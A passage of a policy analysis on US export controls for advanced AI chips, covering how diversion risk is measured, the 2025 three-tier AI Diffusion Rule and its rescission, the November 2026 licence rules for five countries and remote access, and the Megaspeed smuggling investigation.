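The State Department's checks on arms exports show how unstable such rates can be. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the share of checks with unfavourable results fell from 41.4% to 22% in Europe between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and rose from 16.7% to 50% in South and Central Asia. Only about 16 of the checks begun in 2025 were in South and Central Asia. Across all regions, the most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate.

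A country's record also depends on how hard inspectors look:

detected diversions = actual diversions × chance of detecting each one.

Suppose smugglers divert 100 shipments through one country, where inspectors find 5%, and 20 through another, where inspectors find 50%. The official record would show five cases in the first country and ten in the second, so the second would look twice as bad even though it had one-fifth as much smuggling.

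The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's audit *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) found that BIS could not say how well it targeted its checks. Staff chose targets by different methods, with one searching the previous 12 months of transactions and another going back five years. None of them did risk assessments or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. Checks relating to Russia and Belarus rose from 174 in the 2022 fiscal year to 502 in 2023, while unfavourable results rose from 2 to 36. Without records of how staff chose targets, it is very hard to tell whether diversion increased or staff became better at finding it.

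A clean record may also mean that nobody checked. Over five years, BIS opened 642 post-shipment checks for about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong. In *Enforcement Efforts to Combat China's Military-Civilian Fusion Strategy* (2026), the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that inspectors had never carried out 23 of these checks, and that BIS managers did not know this until the audit. In 13 other cases, the check had an unfavourable result, but staff had not put the Chinese parties on the agency's watch list.

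Even an accurate result may be better evidence about a company than about its government. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List* (2025) notes that the April 2025 additions included companies in Finland and Turkey, both NATO members.

Random checks would make countries easier to compare. If inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen shipments to a country and found no failures, the supplier could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 1%. But BIS does only enough checks each year to cover about six countries this way, and it would have to give up all its targeted checks to do so.

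Trade statistics cover every country at much lower cost. An analyst can compare the number of servers that one country reports exporting to a host with the number the host reports importing, or look for a sudden rise in the host's exports to a neighbour of a barred country. Gaps between the two figures can have innocent causes, such as freight charges, delays and goods that only pass through a port. Albright and colleagues also consider customs product codes too broad for strategic goods.

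Electricity supply provides a cross-check on where imported chips are. An Nvidia H200 draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 50,000 of them need about 65 megawatts. If a host has imported that many but its data centres can power only 20 megawatts of servers, most of the chips are in storage or somewhere else. Checks like these work best for large flows. In March 2026 US prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Diversion on that scale might well show up in national statistics, but the diversion of a few dozen servers would not.

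### Choosing the weights

To rank countries, a supplier has to put the indicators on a common scale and decide how much each one counts. Suppose country P scores 0.9 on alignment and 0.5 on enforcement, while country Q scores 0.6 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.7 on alignment and 0.3 on enforcement,

P = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
Q = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66.

Other rules give other answers.

| Rule | P | Q | Ranked higher |
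|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 alignment, 0.3 enforcement | 0.78 | 0.66 | P |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 0.3 alignment, 0.7 enforcement | 0.62 | 0.74 | Q |
| Weakest link (the lower score counts) | 0.50 | 0.60 | Q |

Neither country changes between the rows. An official who wanted P in the top tier could put it there just by giving alignment a little more than half the weight.

A weighted average lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is hard to defend for diversion, as the example of the loyal ally with weak customs showed. A weakest-link rule fits better where a host needs both qualities, but it ignores every score but the lowest, so a country with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets the same result as one with 0.5 and 0.5. It is also very sensitive to an error in the lowest score.

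The choice of scale can change how much an indicator influences the ranking, even if its official weight stays the same. The UAE's 899 points on the Peddling Peril Index are 0.69 of the maximum possible score. If the supplier sets the lowest country (North Korea, at −188) to zero and the highest to one, the UAE gets 0.86. This scale also widens the gaps between countries, so enforcement would have more influence on the ranking.

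Measurement errors matter most for countries with similar totals. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, P leads Q by 0.74 to 0.68. If P's true alignment is 0.8 instead of 0.9, the two countries tie. None of the alignment measures described above is accurate enough to rule out an error of that size.

Ideally, the weights would depend on which risk the supplier wants to reduce, but a law with a single list of tiers requires the same weights for every risk.

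### Rare risks and false alarms

Even a good indicator will raise many false alarms if dangerous hosts are rare. Suppose that 10 of 150 host countries are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of them and clears 90% of the rest. It catches 8 of the 10 but also flags 14 of the 140 safe countries.

| | True risk | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Cleared | 2 | 126 | 128 |
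| Total | 10 | 140 | 150 |

Only 8 of the 22 flagged countries (36%) are true risks, so a supplier that put all 22 in a restricted tier would wrongly restrict 14 and also miss two dangerous countries that the test cleared. The test is still useful because a flagged country is more than 20 times as likely to be a risk as a cleared one.

A flagged country has a 64% chance of being safe, so under the decision rule given earlier, the supplier should still export to it if the possible loss is less than 1.75 times the possible gain. For a cleared country, the limit is 63 times the gain.

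A second test could sort the flagged countries further. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag on average 6.4 of the 8 true risks and 1.4 of the 14 safe countries, so about 82% of the countries flagged twice would be true risks. But it would also clear some true risks that the first test had caught. The existing indices would make a poor pair of tests because they share data and often the same kinds of expert opinion, so if one index misclassifies a country, another is likely to do the same.

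### Gaming

Once access to chips depends on a published score, governments have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way they can. The Peddling Peril Index gives points for publishing a control list that a researcher can find within about ten minutes. Publishing the list helps exporters, but a government can do it without inspecting any more containers. Albright and colleagues offer governments a full breakdown of their scores, and say that several have used it to find gaps, including some that are easy to fix. They intend this as help, and much of it probably is, but the risk is that a government makes only the easy changes.

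Malaysia's 2025 chip controls show how hard it can be to tell whether a new law makes a country more reliable or only improves its ranking. The controls give officials legal powers over AI chips in transit, which is a real change, but they would also raise Malaysia's score in any index that scores laws. Their effect on smuggling depends on inspections and prosecutions that will take years to observe.

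Rankings can also come under pressure from inside. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data in ways that favoured China and Saudi Arabia. A US agency that ranked chip hosts would face similar pressure from diplomats and from companies with sales at stake.

A supplier could keep its formula secret, as the Pentagon does with its limits on disclosing military secrets. Secrecy makes the formula harder to game, but it also prevents honest governments from seeing what to fix and outsiders from finding mistakes. Indicators that are hard to fake are a better defence. For example, sustaining prosecutions of well-connected traders is harder than passing a law.

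### Formulas and expert judgement

Defenders of indicators reply that officials who don't use them still rank countries, but by unwritten rules. Those officials also favour some qualities over others and raise false alarms, though no one can calculate how many. The auditors' findings about BIS support this reply, because staff who used their own methods left nothing for a supervisor to check. A published score at least lets a host point out a wrong figure or a missing law.

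Formulas have also predicted well in other fields. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules did at least as well as clinicians at predicting how people would behave. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and that experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies.

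The evidence applies only partly to host countries. Most of those studies concerned patients, students or prisoners, and researchers could find out later what had happened to each person. A supplier has far fewer cases, and it may never learn which hosts leaked chips. A smuggling network might also study the formula to beat it, which patients don't usually do.

Experts may know things that no index contains, such as the character of a new customs chief. Albright and colleagues allowed for this by letting experts adjust some scores, and the adjustments to the financing part of the index affected 13 countries. A supplier could do the same if officials had to record each adjustment and the reason for it. It could then use a random sample of end-use checks to find out whether the formula or the officials had done better.

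## The three country tiers of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS placed every country in one of three tiers for AI chip exports. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, and exporters had until 15 May to comply. BIS never enforced it. The rule sets out the terms for each tier in detail but explains the ranking in about a sentence.

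### The terms for each tier

Until then, exporters had needed licences mainly for countries in the D groups and for companies that failed the headquarters test. The new rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. BIS wanted the worldwide requirement partly to see where chips were going and who was using them.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
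|---|---|---|
| Top | Besides the United States: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand; the UK and Norway; and ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland) | No licence and no national cap for companies based in the tier |
| Middle | About 150 others, including Poland, Israel, India and Saudi Arabia | Small orders without a licence; larger ones with a licence, up to a national cap |
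| Bottom | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

Chip sales to the 18 top-tier countries still carried some conditions, although the White House announced that no restrictions applied. A buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies based outside the tier, or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The exception for these countries also depended on where the buyer had its headquarters. A company headquartered in Poland, which was in the middle tier, could not use it for a data centre in Berlin.

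For each middle-tier country, BIS set a cap of 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The usual yardstick for such figures is the Nvidia H100, which has the same peak speed as the H200 and a TPP of about 15,830. The cap in H100s was therefore

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 chips.

BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the chips it had licensed for a country reached that country's cap, and would refuse further applications after that. Applicants had to show a firm purchase order, which would have made it harder to reserve part of a country's allowance without a real sale. A government could double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Companies that BIS had approved in advance under security conditions could exceed the national caps.

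The cap of 50,000 H100s was the same for every country, whatever its size. It allowed Malta one H100 for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000. In Malaysia, it would have fallen far short of what developers were already building. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, cited projections that Malaysia would have about 3,500 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, with nearly half of it suited to the most powerful AI chips. Fifty thousand H100s draw roughly 65 megawatts, about 4% of that half.

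CSIS also pointed out that the cap would allow fewer chips as chips improved, from about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s to about 13,000 of its GB300s. The total computing power would have stayed the same, but developers were enlarging their training clusters every year, so the cap would have left a country further behind the leaders in 2027 than in 2025. This was partly deliberate, since BIS wanted buyers in the middle tier to be able to develop any model short of the most advanced.

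Small orders did not count towards the cap. Each buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, although exporters had to notify BIS of shipments of more than about 200. The exemption suited universities and hospitals, but shell companies could have used it to get around the cap. Thirty of them, each buying the maximum, could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year.

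The rule made access easier for some countries, including Saudi Arabia. Exporters had previously needed a licence to send even one advanced chip there, and could now send small orders without one. Exports to Poland had needed no licence, but were now subject to a national cap, on the same terms as Saudi Arabia.

BIS used the same list of 18 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although a spy can copy weights, while smugglers have to move chips physically. Companies based in the top tier could store such weights in any country outside the bottom tier if they met security requirements. Other companies needed a licence to store them outside the top tier, and BIS would review their applications with a presumption of denial.

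### The two stated grounds

BIS described the top tier as low-risk destinations where the government had "implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies" and where an "ecosystem" would encourage firms to use AI to advance "common national security and foreign policy interests".

Six pages later, BIS listed the same 18 countries when explaining the controls on model weights, but worded both conditions differently. The government's measures had to be "with a view to preventing diversion", which a well-intentioned but ineffective law could satisfy. The ecosystem only had to encourage uses of AI with "significant economic benefits". An ally that spends heavily on defence but has few AI companies might meet only the first version of the ecosystem condition, and a rich neutral country might meet only the second.

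BIS already had a list relevant to the diversion condition, the upper Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) list of low-risk destinations, which had 37 countries in January 2025. It included 17 of the 18 top-tier countries, all except Taiwan, which was on the lower list. The other 20 countries on the upper list, including Poland, the three Baltic states, Portugal and Switzerland, went into the middle tier.

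Strong Chinese demand for AI chips could justify a stricter standard than for most goods on the control list, and therefore a shorter list of top-tier countries, but a stricter test of the same quality should not have put Taiwan ahead of 20 countries that BIS had previously considered safer. The Peddling Peril Index also fits the list poorly. Singapore was in the middle tier, yet it outscored at least 15 of the 18 top-tier countries in the index's 2023/2024 edition. BIS may have worried more about the volume of electronics passing through Singapore's port, but that is a concern about exposure to smuggling rather than about whether a government "has implemented measures".

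The ecosystem condition is harder to test because BIS did not define the term. If it meant support for American security policy, it seems odd that Spain was in the first tier and Poland in the second. NATO estimated that in 2024 Poland spent about 4.1% of GDP on defence, the highest share in the alliance, and Spain about 1.3%, the lowest. If it meant an economy that would make good use of AI, Israel's omission from the first tier is surprising, since Nvidia employs thousands of engineers there. New Zealand's inclusion is equally surprising on that reading, although it shares intelligence closely with the United States.

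| Country | US defence treaty | STA list | Tier in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes | Upper | Middle |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Yes | Upper | Middle |
| Portugal | Yes | Upper | Middle |
| Switzerland | No | Upper | Middle |
| Israel | No | Lower | Middle |
| Ireland | No | Upper | Top |
| New Zealand | Suspended | Upper | Top |
| Taiwan | No | Lower | Top |

NATO membership does not explain the list either, since only 12 of the alliance's 31 other members joined the United States in the top tier.

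### Why some allies were missing

BIS gave only the two general conditions when it set out the list, with no reasons for individual countries. Explanations of why Poland or Israel failed those conditions are therefore guesses by outsiders.

CSIS inferred from the omissions that the United States applied an unofficial second filter and wanted loyal allies whose re-export controls and enforcement also closely resembled its own. CSIS suggested that officials saw Eastern European countries as diversion risks, and that Switzerland's neutrality and India's tradition of non-alignment counted against them.

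These guesses are plausible, but other countries on the list make some of them doubtful. Ireland is also militarily neutral and was in the top tier. Eastern Europe's location near Russia could make smuggling easier, but Finland, which has the longest Russian border of any EU member, was in the top tier too. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment reached nearly the opposite judgement about the missing allies. They wrote that Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe presented little risk of smuggling or poor governance. Neither they nor CSIS offered country-by-country figures.

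Bargaining power may have mattered as well. The Netherlands and Japan make essential chipmaking equipment, and the United States needed both countries to keep restricting its sale to China. Taiwan and South Korea manufacture most of the world's advanced chips and memory. Putting any of the four in the middle tier would have angered a government whose help the controls depended on. Bargaining power could explain Taiwan's promotion, though not New Zealand's. Planned AI data-centre capacity offers another partial explanation. CSIS counted nine top-tier countries with more than a gigawatt planned, against four in the middle tier. But two of those four, Malaysia and India, had about as much planned as top-tier Australia, or more.

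The list split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle. This is odd because all 27 apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports, with the same control list, so their laws on diversion are largely identical. But national authorities issue the licences and investigate breaches, and they vary in staff and skill. BIS may have had good reasons to rate Germany's enforcement differently from Bulgaria's, but it did not publish them.

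A border between tiers inside the EU would also have been very hard to police. Sending a server from Germany to Poland would have been a re-export requiring a licence, but goods cross that border without customs checks. Smugglers could have evaded the cap by buying servers in Germany and driving them to Poland, even though honest companies would have obeyed it.

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that its member states should be able to buy chips without limits. Polish officials also protested. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reported complaints from India and Israel about their exclusion from the favoured group. Excluded governments could not easily respond to the decision because BIS had not told them which of the two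 conditions they had failed.

### Control, promotion and leverage

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy explained the rule as a compromise between three US aims: keeping control of the most powerful systems, promoting sales of American technology, and using access to chips as leverage over other governments. The best argument for the tiers is that they let the United States pursue all three in a single system.

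One argument for worldwide controls is that smugglers can move to another country if BIS adds licence requirements only where it has found smuggling. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. In 2023 it extended controls to the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because of concerns about diversion, and smuggling later appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted in May 2025 that new controls there might push smuggling to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. In November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on Brazil as well as four Southeast Asian countries. Brazil's inclusion fits the prediction, but it only shows that officials were worried about smuggling there and doesn't measure how many chips were smuggled.

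The rule was meant to promote exports by leaving ordinary trade alone. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence. Those orders may account for a much smaller share of computing power, because a single large data centre may buy more chips than hundreds of universities. Still, a hospital in Brazil or a research laboratory in Poland could probably have bought everything it needed without a licence.

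The United States offered to double a country's cap if its government aligned its export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with those of the United States. The cap gave Washington leverage, since a government with unlimited access has little reason to sign anything. A published offer also seems easier to administer than separate bargains with every country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recalled that the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the UAE. They doubted that the State and Commerce departments could handle dozens of such negotiations at once. The tiers would have reduced this burden, but officials would still have had to assess the assurances of each government that wanted a higher cap.

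The one attraction of the published caps for host countries was clarity. CSIS expected the UAE to welcome it after months of negotiating over individual deals. A developer in Abu Dhabi could have planned around a known limit until the end of 2027.

### Objections and replies

Ten days after the announcement, the US think tank Brookings criticised the caps in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). It said they imposed an artificial scarcity on about 150 countries, managed by a small group of approved American companies. It compared the system to central planning and predicted that the approved companies would lobby for rules that kept out newcomers. It also warned that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE would respond by investing in computing power that did not depend on the United States and by forming closer technology ties with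 China.

Defenders of the tiers could answer that buyers had nowhere else to go. The foreign direct product rule would have covered most new suppliers' chips, and China was short of chips itself. CSIS cited a projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI processors in the United States alone. CSIS expected China to serve its own market first.

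This reply is much stronger for 2025 than for 2035, because Brookings was describing what governments would build over a decade, and a cap gives them a reason to start. The cap would also have hurt American sales immediately, even if no one found another supplier, because a country that had reached it could not have bought more Nvidia chips through an ordinary licence.

CSIS doubted that middle-tier countries would simply join China. It thought several might cooperate on a "Third Way", combining less powerful chips of their own with freely available models to gain some independence from both the United States and China. CSIS thought the limits on chip numbers did less damage than the message that these countries could never be among the leaders in AI. Few of them had been serious contenders to build the most advanced models anyway, but CSIS considered being barred from competing different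 from being told they would not win.

Such a project would take years and a lot of money, and most of the countries involved would still have had access to American cloud services. CSIS itself thought the open chip designs these countries might rely on were not ready. Nobody can check its prediction, or the one from Brookings, because BIS never applied the caps. CSIS also wrongly forecast that the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule.

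Malaysia shows how the two sides could disagree over the same facts. CSIS ranked it as the country the rule would hurt most, and cited projections that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027. Those leases would give Malaysian developers a large and lawful customer, but they also gave American officials a reason for the cap.

Waiting for American approval was also a financial risk for developers in the middle tier. CSIS described projects that had borrowed heavily on the assumption that tenants would arrive quickly. If approval was slow, loan payments would fall due while the building stood empty. The obvious solution was to lease the space to an American cloud company that BIS had already approved. A host country could reasonably suspect that the rule was partly meant to have this effect, since BIS said openly that it wanted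 to preserve American leadership in AI.

### Carnegie's proposed changes

A week before the compliance date, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued that the Trump administration should keep the tiers but correct them. In their view, the alternatives all had drawbacks. Restricting every country would alienate close allies and cut American companies off from foreign markets. Restricting hardly any country outside the embargoed group would give up leverage and let smuggling continue. Bargaining with each country separately would require more officials than the government had.

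They first proposed a larger top tier that could include the whole EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland. This would raise the number of countries besides the United States from 18 to 38 and remove the tier border inside the single market. The larger tier would resemble BIS's upper STA list, but without Argentina, India and Turkey, and with Taiwan, Israel, Malta and Cyprus added. Admitting the whole EU has a drawback for a supplier worried about rivals' influence, because the tier would include Hungary, whose government was then courting Chinese investment and keeping close relations with Russia.

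They also wanted the United States to say openly that a country could move up a tier. The rule had offered a higher cap but had not mentioned promotion to the top tier. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would not have published exact requirements, because vagueness would preserve bargaining power. CSIS preferred clear requirements for moving up, with an intermediate tier for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

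The CSIS version would be more useful to a host. A government can hire inspectors or pass a law if it knows that doing so will improve its access, but it cannot plan around an unspecified "attractive offer". The AUKUS law, which required the president to tell Congress what an ally's controls lacked, shows that the United States can state such requirements. But publishing them makes it awkward to refuse a country that meets them, and American officials may want to keep the freedom to refuse for other reasons.

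The Carnegie proposal would have kept India in the middle tier but given it a higher cap, with the prospect of further increases through an agreement. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered India strategically important and thought it would reach the standard limit quickly because of its size. They did not propose a number for the higher cap. They also did not suggest adjusting caps in general to population or planned capacity, so other large countries in the tier would have kept the same cap as much smaller ones.

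They proposed cutting the licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300 to make shell companies less useful, then doubling it annually for three years to keep up with better chips. The allowance would have reached about 2,400 after the third doubling, above the original limit. They also wanted to drop a rule that stopped approved cloud companies from putting more than 7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country.

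### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that the agency would tell its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime and would issue a replacement later. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a much simpler one. It also objected that the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Unlike the complexity, which was a fault in the drafting, this objection would apply to almost any published ranking.

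The rule then stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, although the government did not enforce it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress overturn them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided that the planned rescission was not yet a final action it could review, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule. BIS had not sent that instruction to Congress.

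BIS sent the White House budget office a rule on 26 February 2026 that would have rescinded parts of the framework, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By then companies were unsure which older controls still applied. BIS did not resolve one of these doubts, about the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, until 31 May, when it issued the guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

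BIS formally ended the tiers on 19 November 2026, when it removed the worldwide licence requirement, the list of 18 countries and the national caps. It kept a few provisions, including a licence exception for companies that need controlled chips to develop, make or store such products, as Morrison Foerster noted. In place of the tiers, it restored the older licence requirement for the D groups and added five more countries.

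## Diversion risk as a reason to restrict friendly countries

The five countries BIS added in November 2026 were Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The United States has no arms embargo on any of them and has an official partnership of some kind with each. BIS restricted them because of the risk of diversion.

### Two new licence requirements

BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. One part of the rule requires a licence, which BIS can grant, for exporting or re-exporting advanced AI chips to any of the five countries or transferring them within one. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as someone reports the transactions. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, wrote that the American companies must file these reports every month,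 but Morrison Foerster places the duty on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The other part concerns remote access and applies worldwide. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS expects sellers to investigate who owns their customers. The rule's text covers data centres "wherever located", and the test is where the customers are based, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the control as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

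A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that already served them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to keep serving them. BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on shopping sites and social media.

Some invented cases show how the two parts fit together.

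| Buyer and use | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, 500 H200s in Malaysia for local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| American company, 500 H200s in Malaysia for local customers | No | US headquarters, subject to reporting |
| American company, 1,000 H200s in Malaysia, all rented to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | 15.8 million TPP is above the threshold |
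| German company, 1,000 H200s in Germany, all rented to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | The data-centre control applies worldwide |
| German company, 500 H200s in Germany, all rented to a Chinese AI developer | No | 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |

The rule also affects companies that design chips. When a factory makes an advanced processor for an outside designer, BIS presumes the processor is a controlled AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The factory has fewer ways to show this if the designer is in a place where AI chips need a licence. A start-up in Singapore that wants a factory in Taiwan to make its processor may therefore face more questions than before, even if it has never imported an Nvidia chip.

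### What the threshold means in chips

The threshold equals about 760 H200s, which together would draw about one megawatt. The equivalent in newer chips is about 330 B200s or 200 GB300s, by the conversions CSIS used for the 2025 caps. BIS counts data centres together if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system.

BIS wants to keep companies from embargoed countries from training advanced models, and the threshold can be compared with the 10²⁶ operations that the 2025 rule used to identify the most advanced ones. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If a cluster achieves 40% of that peak in practice, the training run takes

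10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years.

A Chinese company could not realistically train such a model in a single data centre just below the threshold, but it could train smaller models there or run existing ones for its customers.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known case of suspected chip diversion in Southeast Asia involves Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the case in a joint statement on the day BIS announced the rule. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department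 then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The two departments did not disclose what the inspectors found. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

Press reports give large sums for Megaspeed's chip dealings, but the sums measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, a summary of a 2025 New York Times investigation, put the company's spending on Nvidia processors at roughly $2 billion. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported an allegation that Megaspeed had sent more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Johnson cited reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed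 and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. The $7.5 billion would buy about 190,000 chips if each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000. That is nearly four times what the 2025 caps would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspectors.

The most concrete public evidence comes from Indonesia. Earlier in 2026, officials there raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without graphics chips, according to a Straits Times report that Ang cites. This suggests nobody ever installed the chips there, but it does not show where they went. They could be in China, in a warehouse or in another Indonesian data centre.

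According to Max Cherney of Reuters, the New York Times reported that customers in China appeared to be using Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia remotely. Taking the chips into China without a licence would have broken US law, but renting them to Chinese customers from Malaysia might not have. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to US export rules, and had confirmed this in 2014. US export controls therefore did not generally bar such rentals until November 2026.

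The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the headquarters test for AI chips to November 2023. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, anyone selling it advanced chips after that date needed a licence, even for a data centre in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware described Megaspeed as having clear Chinese connections, while Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. In the new rule, BIS also commented on the legality of earlier remote-access deals. Morrison Foerster called those comments significant but contestable.

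If Megaspeed kept its chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, the case is a good argument for the worldwide data-centre control but weak evidence of diversion, BIS's stated reason for listing Malaysia.

### Why these five countries?

In the summary and background that open the rule, BIS gave the same reason for all five countries and no figures for any of them. It called the risk of diversion "higher-than-normal" in the summary and "unacceptable" in the background, which are different standards. A country's risk can be above normal but still worth accepting for the sake of trade, and a normal risk may be too high if demand from smugglers is strong enough.

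The Megaspeed allegations involve Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, so they could explain three of the five listings. American worries about Thailand began before the scandal. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department was drafting limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand.

Brazil's inclusion on the list is the hardest to explain. ByteDance has announced plans for a large TikTok data centre there, which may have drawn officials' attention. But a Chinese-owned company operating openly raises concerns about ownership and remote access, which other controls cover, more than about diversion. The United States and Brazil had also quarrelled in 2025, when the United States imposed 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods, partly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. There is no direct evidence that the quarrel influenced the list, but BIS's brief explanation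 does little to rule this out.

It is also unclear who chose the countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS has some of the best evidence on where chips are diverted, because it carries out the end-use checks and keeps the licensing records, but outsiders do not know whether the rule's writers used that evidence.

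Officials had probably been preparing the rule for some time before they announced it, because it runs to 132 pages and Morrison Foerster noted that the industry had generally anticipated some of the changes.

### How much diversion there is

American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since January 2025. The Commerce and Justice departments say the cases involve billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the March 2026 case about servers sent through Southeast Asia accounts for $2.5 billion of that. Not all of the charges have led to convictions, and they cover only the smuggling that investigators found.

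Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Tom's Hardware reported that illicit imports make up only a fraction of China's computing capacity, but argued that even small additions can help its leading developers. Both statements could be true, because a few thousand of the best chips matter a great deal to a laboratory that has none, even if they add little to the national total.

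Sales figures can mislead about where chips are shipped. Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue in fiscal year 2025 to Singapore, a country of six million people. But Singapore's second trade minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Many companies pay through Singaporean offices for goods that go elsewhere. Some of those goods may still be diverted, but they would not pass through Singapore's customs.

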